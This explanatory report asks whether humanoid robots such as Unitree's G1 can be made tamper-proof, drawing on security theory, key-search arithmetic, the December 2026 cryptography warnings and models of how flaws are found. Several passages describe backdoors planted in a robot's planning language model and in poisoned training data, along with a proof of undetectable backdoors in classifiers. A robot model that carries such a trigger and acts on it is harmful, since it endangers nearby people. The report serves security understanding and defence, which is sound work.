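# Can a humanoid robot be made tamper-proof? Attacker time, the record of digital security, and defences for networked robots

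## What the claim says, and what there is to attack in a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human body, moved by electric motors and controlled by onboard computers. An autonomous one chooses its movements based on sensor readings and people's requests. Companies have begun limited trials of such robots in factories, hospitals and shops. These robots use the same kinds of processors, operating systems and radios as other connected devices, so the old question of whether anyone can keep intruders out of a computer for good applies to them too. Specialists speak of a device's tamper resistance, meaning how much time, skill and money it takes to alter the device or read its secrets without permission. They seldom promise that a device is tamper-proof.

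The popular answer is that anything digital can eventually be altered or hacked. The best-known short version, called Hypponen's law, comes from a December 2016 tweet by the Finnish security researcher Mikko Hypponen: "Whenever an appliance is described as being 'smart', it's vulnerable." Hypponen (2017) later explained that "smart" here means connected to a network, and that such devices are vulnerable for two reasons. One is technical flaws, which updates can repair, though he expected new ones to keep appearing indefinitely. The other is people, who leave factory passwords in place. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet, a collection of more than 100,000 household devices under an attacker's control, disrupted a large part of the internet for several hours. It had spread by trying common default passwords. Hypponen's law therefore also covers devices whose code works as its programmers intended.

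Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, starts from the broader premise that everyday machines are now computers. In a magazine passage that KUNC's *Click Here To Kill Everybody* (2018) reproduces, he describes an oven as a computer that makes things hot and a car as a system of over 100 computers with four wheels and an engine. By the same reasoning, a humanoid robot is a group of computers with limbs. The publisher's description of his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* states that all computers can be hacked and that those on the internet are the most exposed. In the book's chapter titles, Schneier argues that computers are still hard to secure, patching is failing, and the risks are becoming catastrophic.

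### Four claims in one sentence

"Anything digital can eventually be hacked" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Someone with the right equipment can physically rewrite stored bits. Laboratory work on chips bears on this. It is close to true by definition, since the maker had to write the bits in the first place, and an attacker can unsolder a chip with permanent contents and fit another. But rewriting bits does not guarantee a working robot. If the start-up process checks its software, the altered machine may simply fail to start.
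2. Every complex system contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. Mathematical proofs can settle this for some programs. For programs too large to prove correct, the evidence is the record of flaws that people keep finding. A single flawless system would refute the word "every", provided that it was complex enough to count.
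3. A persistent attacker will find such a flaw and make it work. This depends on attacker time, the hours of skilled work, human or automated, that go into the search. It also depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a system not yet broken into will be. The rate may hold steady as the search goes on, or dwindle as the easy flaws run out. Models of the search bear on this, as do histories of how long locked devices stayed locked.
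4. The attacker will succeed at a price worth paying. Here the evidence is hours, wages and equipment, set against what the attacker gains.

The price is the least obvious of these, because attackers value different things. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one researcher spent about three months on a commercial humanoid before he gained full control of it from Bluetooth range. The work earned him $6,700 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). He did the work even though this is a poor return on three months of expert labour.

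In the summary of his book *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable*, Hypponen observes that nobody can hack a mechanical watch, while hacking a smartwatch "might be hard, but it's doable". He also maintains that devices are more secure now than ever, and points to phones and game consoles, which accept software only through the maker's store. Both views can be true, because a device can remain breakable in principle while becoming harder to break. His console example concerns malware from strangers, though, and doesn't cover owners who want to alter their own consoles.

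### The parts of a humanoid

The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is a convenient example because outsiders have taken it apart. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) opened a G1's chest plate, identified the chips on its main board and then mapped its software.

The developer version of the G1 has two computers. One has a Rockchip processor and runs Unitree's own motion program, which customers cannot change. In the set-up documented in OpenMind's *unitree g1 humanoid*, the other is an Nvidia Orin on which developers run their own programs, including AI software. This division only weakly separates the AI software from the motors. A student team at Carnegie Mellon University built a software bridge to the G1 that sends walking speeds and arm commands at a high level of control, and commands each joint motor directly at a low level. A customer's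 program can therefore command individual joints without root access (full administrative control) on the motion computer.

These programs exchange messages through middleware. The G1 uses ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, and DDS, a standard for passing data between programs. Mayoral-Vilches found the robot running a ROS 2 release whose support had ended in May 2023, more than two years before his report. He counted 22 services on the robot, including ones for balance, speech, video and networking.

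Bluetooth handles the first connection to a phone and the Wi-Fi settings. The phone app then exchanges video and control messages with the robot, and Unitree's cloud servers help set up the connection between them. The cloud account matters as much as any part inside the body, because a stranger can gain the owner's access by getting into the account or through a server that fails to check who owns which robot. Mayoral-Vilches also observed the robot sending its state and sensor data to outside servers over persistent connections without the user's explicit consent.

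Updates also arrive over the internet. They replace the firmware, which is the stored software that starts and runs the hardware. The update services are among the first programs to start when the robot boots. Whoever controls the update channel can replace much of the robot's software.

Above the motors sits the policy, the program that decides how to move. In a growing number of robots it is a learned policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. A safety filter may stand between the policy and the motors. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, describe the usual design. The filter computes a danger score φ for each hazard, negative when the robot is safe and positive when it is not. It then picks the command closest to the policy's own command that still keeps φ within a set limit on its rate of change:

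minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to dφ/dt ≤ ρ(φ)

Here u_ref is the policy's command, u is the command that reaches the motors, and ρ is the rule for how φ may change. Suppose the robot must stay 30 centimetres from a person, and φ is the required distance minus the actual one. At 50 centimetres φ is −20, and a design called the Safe Set Algorithm lets the policy's command through unchanged. At 20 centimetres φ is +10, and the filter must choose a command that lowers φ at a fixed rate or faster. Because all of this is software, an intruder with root access on the computer that runs the filter can switch the filter off.

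The emergency stop can also be software. Unitree documentation for an older four-legged robot describes a "soft emergency stop", triggered by a button combination on the remote control, that puts the motors into a damping mode. A safety controller, by contrast, is separate hardware that can stop or limit the robot without relying on its main computers. Only this second kind of stop can be expected to work when an intruder controls the rest of the robot.

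A robot's attack surface is every point where an outsider can touch it or send something to it. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies and sorted 39 known attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from the mechanical body up to conversation with people. The security problems clustered at the boundaries between layers, where one part accepts data from another.

### Four attackers

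An attacker's options depend first on access. A remote attacker has only an internet connection, and can target the cloud service, the owner's account, the update channel or a robot left exposed online. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) cites internet-wide scans that found exposed installations of ROS, the framework's earlier generation, that might let outsiders read sensors and even move robots. In a talk abstract published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, three researchers report a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

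An attacker within radio range can use Bluetooth or Wi-Fi from the next room or the street. Many people can get this close to a humanoid, since the robots work among strangers. Surve and colleagues call them "perimeter-less assets" because no fence or locked server room keeps the public away. Some people in the room can attack a robot without breaking into its systems. Bao and colleagues imagine a hospital visitor who asks a robot to fetch a glass of water in order to lead it into a position where its filter can no longer prevent a collision.

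An attacker inside the maker or one of its suppliers, such as an employee who can reach the update server or a firm that supplies a component, starts with trusted access that other attackers have to steal. AI models widen this group. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes how researchers at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in the language model that planned a robot's tasks. When a request to cut an apple included a trigger word, the robot used a plastic knife on a fake hand instead. Backdoors may also enter earlier, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robot models built on large language models can inherit them from poisoned training data. Ordinary testing may miss them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robots that run on such models, cites a poisoned component that behaved normally until a particular object came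 into view.

The last kind of attacker has physical access to the robot, and may be a thief, a repair worker, a second-hand buyer or the lawful owner. Published flaws seldom require such access. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on an open database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software, in which 897 of 1,134 assessed records describe attacks over a network or from nearby, and only eight require someone to touch the hardware. Those figures reflect what researchers chose to look for and publish, so they don't measure how well robots resist physical tampering.

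The owner with unlimited private time is nevertheless the hardest case for a defender. An online service can lock an account after a few bad guesses, and its staff can notice an intruder, but nobody is watching a robot in a garage. Its owner can disconnect it from the network to block updates that would fix a flaw. He can try as many times as he likes, and if he ruins the robot he can buy another. He can also use methods that a remote attacker can't, such as measuring the power a chip draws while it handles a secret, or disturbing its voltage to cause an error he can exploit. Any secrets the robot needs to work on its own must be somewhere inside it. An attack need not take long. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) recounts how he and a colleague pooled their money for a Unitree robot dog, worked on it for seven days in the colleague's home, and found two ways of gaining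 control.

The G1 shows that a robot's security depends heavily on where its maker keeps the secrets. Mayoral-Vilches found two layers of encryption around the robot's configuration files. The outer layer used a single key, identical in every G1, and he recovered it. The inner layer mixed in identifiers from the individual robot, and he could not fully break it by studying the files alone. He judged the design probably the most elaborate security yet seen in a commercial robot. His comparison table also credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared key. By his own account, the inner layer protects the files from someone without physical access to the robot or access to its working memory, but an owner has both.

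### What a body adds

Restoring a backup can undo an intruder's changes to a file, but it can't undo physical damage such as a broken wrist. *From bits to atoms* describes robot controllers as boundaries between the digital and the physical, where a change in data becomes a movement, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* points out that the consequences can be immediate and irreversible. Switching the machine off, the standard remedy for a compromised server, is also risky, because a two-legged robot that loses control of its motors can fall on someone nearby. A humanoid also carries cameras and microphones, and an intruder who can steer it can choose what they record.

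Mass production makes these weaknesses more serious because robots of one model run the same firmware, depend on the same cloud and may hold the same keys. An attack that takes months to develop on one robot can then work on all the others. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports a single Bluetooth weakness common to two humanoid and two four-legged models. The researchers who disclosed it said that it would support a worm, malicious software that spreads without human help, with each infected robot searching for others in range. Real attacks on humanoids have so far been rarer than demonstrations, and in 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major one on the public record. But few humanoids were then at work outside pilot projects, so attackers had little to gain, and the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that the robots could resist them.

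## What can be proved about flaws, hidden changes and secret keys

A mathematical proof holds regardless of how many attacks have been recorded. Logicians and cryptographers have proved several limits on what a defender can check or hide, but these limits don't prove that anything digital can be hacked, as people sometimes claim. There are also keys that no attacker could guess in the lifetime of the universe, provided that one unproved assumption holds. In December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, which puts that assumption in question.

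### Checking every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). His theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

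The proof builds on Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a stored password. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and prints the password only once P has stopped. The checker's answer for the new program would then also tell us whether P stops, contradicting Turing's result.

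Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to malicious software in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. His proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a procedure D that correctly labels every program as "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program V that runs D on V's own text.
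3. If D's answer is "virus", V stops without doing anything. If the answer is "not a virus", V infects other programs.
4. Either way D has mislabelled V, so no such D exists.

Cohen also tested a virus on a working Unix computer. In each of five runs, it gained every privilege on the machine in under an hour by spreading through programs users shared in the ordinary way.

Both theorems are about a single checker that must be right about every program. Any given checker gets some program wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is a program nobody can judge. Someone who knows how D works can predict D's answer about V, and so knows what V will do. Many programs are also simple enough to judge by reading them.

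Engineers avoid the theorems by not requiring a checker to give a definite answer for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can reject every dangerous program, but it will also reject some harmless ones. Compilers for memory-safe programming languages work this way. Programmers can also write a proof alongside the program and have a computer check each step, as one research group did for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Such a proof covers only what its specification includes, so a proven program can still leak data through the hardware in a way the specification leaves out.

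Rice's theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A robot's memory is finite, so in principle someone could follow the machine through all its possible states. But 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^137,000,000,000 states, which is too many to check in practice.

The theorems therefore give little support to the second of the four claims, that every complex system contains a vulnerability. They do mean that a robot maker who accepts other people's programs can't have a perfect scanner for them. The maker can still require programs to be written in a form that a cautious checker can approve.

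### A hidden change in the compiler

Programmers write and inspect source code, but a robot runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed in stages how a compiler could insert malicious code that neither the programmer nor an inspector would see in the program's source.

1. A program can print its own complete text, along with any extra text that its author wants it to carry.
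2. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Thompson used this to teach a C compiler a new symbol. He gave the symbol's numeric code once and compiled. He could then delete the number from the source, because the working compiler already contained it.
3. A dishonest programmer could alter the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this.
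4. He therefore adds another alteration, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes. After compiling this version once and installing it, he restores the original source.

From then on, the installed compiler turns clean compiler source into a corrupted compiler. An inspector can read all the source of the login program and the compiler and find nothing. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that the same trick works at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor, where it is even harder to find. He credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier operating system, Multics. Thompson had also built the corrupted compiler, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox published Thompson's original code and ran it.

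Attackers have since used a simpler version of the idea, in which the altered tool did not reproduce itself as Thompson's did. In 2015 someone distributed altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, in China, and developers who used them unknowingly put malicious code into their own apps.

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), and gave a formal proof of the method in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The tester has a suspect compiler A, its source code S, and an unrelated compiler T.

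1. Use T to compile S. The result, X, differs from A byte for byte because T generates code in its own way. But X should behave as A is supposed to, since both come from S.
2. Use X to compile S, giving Y.
3. Use A to compile S, and compare the output with Y.

If A does not carry Thompson's change, A and X behave the same way and work on the same input, so their outputs should be identical to the last bit. If A does carry the change, it copies it into its output, while Y is clean, so the comparison shows a difference. Wheeler ran the test on a small C compiler, the widely used GCC compiler and a Lisp compiler that a researcher had deliberately corrupted.

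The test works only if T translates S correctly and carries no hidden change aimed at S, though T may be slow or have unrelated flaws. The computer and the comparison tool must also be trustworthy. The compiler must produce the same output every time, with nothing that varies, such as the date. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If an insider has put a backdoor in the source itself, both versions will contain it, and someone has to find it by reading the source.

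A robot maker can meet these conditions for its own compilers. Its customers would also need the source code to check the robot's software, and Unitree doesn't give them the source code for the G1's motion program.

A learned policy is a harder case because it has no source code in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training program, but repeating a large training run seldom produces exactly the same network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by testing the classifier's answers with any feasible amount of computing. For one restricted family of models, they showed that even full inspection of the model's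 numbers would not reveal the backdoor. They did not prove this second result for the large networks that control robots.

### Hiding a secret in a program that the owner holds

A robot may have to decrypt its own configuration files with a key that its maker wants to hide from the owner. The maker could try obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. With ideal obfuscation, an owner who studied the rewritten program would learn only what he could learn by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs.

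Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program. Their counterexample uses two long random numbers, a and b, and two programs. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who holds scrambled copies of both can give C to D as input, and D will output 1. Someone with only sealed boxes has no program text to give to D and practically no chance of guessing a, so to him C looks like a program that always outputs 0. The scrambled copies therefore reveal more than the sealed boxes do. The full proof combines C and D into one program, and a stronger version lets the owner recover the whole original program. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but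 anyone who holds a program that encrypts with the key can recover the key from it.

These examples of programs that cannot be hidden were built for the proof, and some useful programs can be hidden. For example, a password checker can store a scrambled form of the password that is infeasible to reverse. But attempts to hide the keys of ordinary ciphers in software have done badly. In 2017 the WhibOx contest invited programmers to conceal a key for AES, the standard cipher, inside a program that anyone could download. Opponents extracted the key from all 94 entries, and the longest any entry lasted was 28 days.

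Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If an obfuscator scrambles one of two programs that are the same size and always give the same outputs, no feasible computation should reveal which one it scrambled. Researchers spent years proposing constructions and breaking many of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) then showed how to achieve the goal, relying on mathematical problems that most cryptographers believe to be hard.

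This restores some of the protection that the impossibility result ruled out. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that a program scrambled in this way leaks no more than any other program of the same size that does the same job. If some such program keeps the key hidden, so does the scrambled one. Sahai and Waters used this in 2014 to turn a secret-key cipher into one whose encryption program can be given to anyone. But if every equivalent program reveals the key, as in the 2001 counterexample, scrambling doesn't hide it. Scrambling also doesn't stop an owner from copying the whole program and running it elsewhere, which doesn't require learning the key. The known constructions are also far too slow for a robot.

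Makers can avoid much of the problem by keeping secret keys out of the robot. To check a signed update, a robot needs only the maker's public key, which need not be hidden from the owner. The private key that creates signatures stays with the maker. A robot does need its own secret key to prove its identity or decrypt stored files. Makers usually put such keys in specially protected chips, although laboratories have extracted keys from some of these chips.

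### Guessing a key

The strongest counterexample to the idea that enough time breaks anything is a secret key of 128 random bits. There are 2^128 possible keys. At 10^18 guesses a second, a full search takes:

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 keys

3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds

3.4 × 10^20 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 1.1 × 10^13 years

This is about 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key after half that time. The search time depends on the key's length. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a machine built for about $250,000 found one in 56 hours. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying every DES key would take less than a tenth of a second.

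The speed in the calculation is arbitrary. Bitcoin miners together made about 10^21 guesses a second at a different puzzle in 2025, and at that speed the search would still take 11 billion years. If an attacker started at 10^18 guesses a second and doubled his speed every two years, he would finish in about 84 years, but by then he would be guessing trillions of times faster than at the start. The search would also use more than 40 million times the world's yearly electricity production at the efficiency of a good Bitcoin chip, about 15 joules per trillion guesses.

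All of this assumes that guessing the key is the best attack, which nobody has proved. For AES with 128-bit keys, the best published general attack, from 2011, cuts the work by about three quarters but would still take about 3 trillion years. A large quantum computer could in theory reduce the search to about 2^64 steps, though it would have to do most of them one after another, and using 256-bit keys would restore the lost safety margin.

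Public-key cryptography, which signatures and most internet connections use, depends more heavily on the assumption. Its public and private keys are mathematically related, so an attacker can try to work out one from the other. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would mean solving a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains open. A proof that no shortcut exists would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether finding solutions is really harder than checking them. If it isn't harder, meaning P equals NP, cryptography would not necessarily be ruined. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) points out that the effect would depend on how efficiently someone could solve the problems in practice.

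One cipher, the one-time pad, needs no such assumption. It combines a message with a random key of the same length, and in 1949 Claude Shannon proved that no amount of computing can break it. Every possible message of that length fits some key, so an attacker learns nothing by guessing keys. But each key is safe to use only once, so a robot that streams video would soon use up its supply.

An attacker has no reason to try every possible key if the right one has been left exposed. Mayoral-Vilches recovered the encryption key shared by every G1 without the trillions of years such a search would take.

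### The warnings of December 2026

Two announcements within three days raised the possibility that AI systems were finding mathematical shortcuts. They concern different discoveries.

On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. The papers deal with lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards meant to withstand future quantum computers, are based on lattice problems. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial under one way of scaling the problems up, so it grows far more slowly than that of an exponential search.

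That advantage appears only at sizes well beyond those in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a review group of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes in the standards, the new method needs far more computing than the best known attacks, which are also impractical. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attacker would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

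Still, Anthropic said the papers lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group expects the attack to improve soon and regards it as an open question whether improvements could ever make the real standards easier to break. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards.

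The other announcement came on 2 December from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US systems and breaks other countries' codes. It disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It warned that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, the NSA wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". A US official confirmed that the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

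The two statements are compatible. The NSA addressed its own warning to operators of classified and military systems, some of whose secrets must be kept for 75 years or more. An adversary can record their encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method becomes practical. The joint statement describes the present danger to everyone. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* also concluded that the agencies were "answering different questions". In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the software developer Filippo Valsorda (2026) suggests another possibility, that the attack may already work but at a price few organisations can pay.

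Only a small group of people knows what the discovery is. The NSA's list of algorithms for operators to find and replace includes the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, a form of public-key cryptography, but not the larger curve P-384 or RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda inferred from this that someone had found an attack on the 256-bit curves that runs on ordinary computers. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the NSA could have issued the same list without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) also note in *Feds* that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

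Bruce Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that an unnamed source he considered reliable had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. He stressed that cryptographers call an algorithm broken once it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, calls the idea a hypothesis. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, at first advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. He later recommended following the NSA's guidelines instead, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. The Register, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reported that British officials have confirmed an undisclosed discovery and see "no immediate threat". The details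 were still unpublished as of 4 December, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the people who knew them were sworn to secrecy.

If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects the calculation above. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, as many as the key search. If, for illustration, a shortcut reduced this to 2^80, an attack at 10^18 steps a second would take two weeks instead of 11 trillion years. But the NSA's list contains only public-key algorithms, so the estimate for a cipher such as AES still stands.

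Robots use both kinds of cryptography. An attacker who broke the public-key part could decrypt previously recorded traffic from a robot, including video from inside someone's home. The attacker could also forge the maker's signature on an update, and every robot that trusted the same key would accept it. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an NSA warning that signature algorithms for firmware can be hard to change during a device's lifetime. The NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A humanoid that depends on its maker's cloud would be difficult to isolate.

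## Models of how attacker time becomes a successful attack

The time needed to guess a key can be calculated from its length, but the time needed to find a vulnerability cannot, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a program contains or how well hidden they are. Researchers use statistical models instead. These models bear on the third of the four claims, that a persistent attacker will find and exploit a flaw.

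### Why testing pays off slowly

Testers find the obvious flaws first. A flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes turns up almost at once, while one that needs a rare combination of inputs may stay hidden for years. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson took a model of this process that engineers had developed for ordinary software failures and applied it to security. The derivation has four steps.

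1. Each flaw has a rate E, the average number of times an hour that random testing would trigger it. The chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−Et).
2. Assume that the maker removes each flaw as soon as a tester finds it. The rate at which new flaws turn up after t hours is then the sum of E × e^(−Et) over all the original flaws.
3. A flaw adds most to this sum if its rate is about 1/t. Testers have already removed most of the flaws that are much easier to find, and they seldom run into the much harder ones.
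4. Suppose the flaws cover a wide range of obscurity evenly, with as many between 1/100 and 1/10 an hour as between 1/1,000 and 1/100. The number of flaws near rate E is then proportional to K/E, where K is a constant, and the sum becomes:

∫ E × (K/E) × e^(−Et) dE = K/t

K is lower when the original code is better. Anderson argues that testers of a large, well-tested program will observe roughly this spread. Even with a different spread, N original flaws can't produce a rate above about 0.37 × N/t, because each flaw adds at most 0.37/t.

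If K is 10, testers find a new flaw every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of work, and every 1,000 hours after 10,000 hours of work. Each tenfold increase in total testing uncovers only about 23 more flaws. The formula agrees with what engineers already knew from the fault records of IBM mainframes, that software needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it should run for 100,000 hours between failures. The formula stops working once testers have tried nearly every possible input and the rate drops to zero, but few large programs are tested that thoroughly.

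### An attacker with 1,000 hours

An earlier paper by Anderson, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. It also contains a much-repeated example, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the paper. A large product has a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can spare only 1,000 hours. Brian, who defends the computer, can call on ten million hours of testing, but he has to find Paddy's flaw before Paddy does.

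Paddy: 1,000,000 flaws × 1,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 flaw expected

Brian: 1,000,000 flaws × 10,000,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 flaws expected

Brian has found 1% of the flaws, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's. He would need almost 700 million hours for an even chance of having found any particular flaw. In the 2002 paper Anderson gives the defender a million hours, which lowers the chance that he has found the attacker's flaw to 0.1%. Paddy finds one flaw on average, which means he has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

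The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the flaws are equally obscure. Under that assumption, Brian's work removes only 1% of what Paddy could find. If the flaws varied in obscurity, as in the K/t model, Brian would already have removed the ones Paddy was most likely to find. With K at 10, Paddy could expect to find only 0.001 flaws in his 1,000 hours, a thousandth of his total in the original example.

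The example also assumes that one flaw is enough. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders win by making a break-in cost more than it is worth, even if they can't make it impossible. One way is to separate parts of a system so that an attacker needs several flaws in a row. If Paddy had to get through three layers in turn, and each took him 1,000 hours on average, his chance of finishing within 1,000 hours would drop from 63% to 8%. An attacker with unlimited time would still succeed, after about 3,000 hours on average.

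### What "eventually" means

The chance that a system remains unbroken depends on its accumulated hazard H, which is the hazard rate added up over time:

chance of survival = e^(−H)

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, H reaches 1 after ten years. The chance of survival is then 37%, and the chance of a break is 63%. If the hazard rate is K/t, the accumulated hazard between times t1 and t2 is K × ln(t2/t1), so:

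chance of survival from t1 to t2 = (t1/t2)^K

Here K counts only discoveries by people who would use them to attack, and t is calendar time, assuming the search goes on at a steady pace. The table compares three invented systems that each start with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. The second has already had one year of testing.

| Hazard rate | Unbroken after 10 years | Unbroken after 100 years | Never broken |
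|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | less than 0.01% | 0% |
| Falls as K/t, with K = 0.1 | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| Halves every year | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A break is certain in the long run only if the accumulated hazard grows without limit. It does in the first two systems. The first has an even chance of being broken within seven years, but the second reaches an even chance only after about a thousand years, far longer than any robot will be in service. In the third system, the accumulated hazard never exceeds 0.144, so the system will probably never be broken. A maker might achieve this with a small program by removing its few flaws without adding new ones.

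Most makers keep adding code, and Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a revision of the 2002 paper, suggests that the new flaws may roughly cancel the benefit of repairs, which would keep the hazard rate level. The hazard per year also stays level if the total hours, t, that people and their AI tools have spent searching double every year, because a hazard of K/t per hour then equals 0.69 × K per year.

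The calculation also changes when the maker stops issuing updates. A hypothetical robot with K = 0.5 and five years of updates behind it has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. If updates continue for another ten years, its chance of surviving that period is (5/15)^0.5, or 58%. Without updates, the remaining flaws stay in place, so the hazard rate stays at 0.1 and the chance is 37%.

Even that is optimistic, because other people continue to publish flaws. Suppose that attackers find one in ten of the flaws and researchers find and publish the other nine. While updates last, the maker can repair the published flaws before many attackers use them. Once updates end, every newly published flaw stays open, the hazard rate rises to 1 a year, and the robot's chance of surviving one year is 37%. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined was in a comparable position, since its ROS 2 release had been out of support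 for more than two years.

### How well the models fit real software

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that finding flaws depletes the supply. According to Anderson's summary, the number of flaws found from any one year's code fell only slowly in later years. After allowing for possible bias in the records, the rate of discovery might even have been constant. That would make real software more like the million-flaw example, in which years of repairs barely hinder the next attacker. Rescorla concluded that publishing and fixing a flaw might do net harm, because repaired systems would be hardly any safer, while unrepaired ones would become trivial to attack.

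Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became significantly less frequent, though the decline was slow. Both results are compatible with a gradually falling hazard rate. However, OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually closely, so other makers may do worse.

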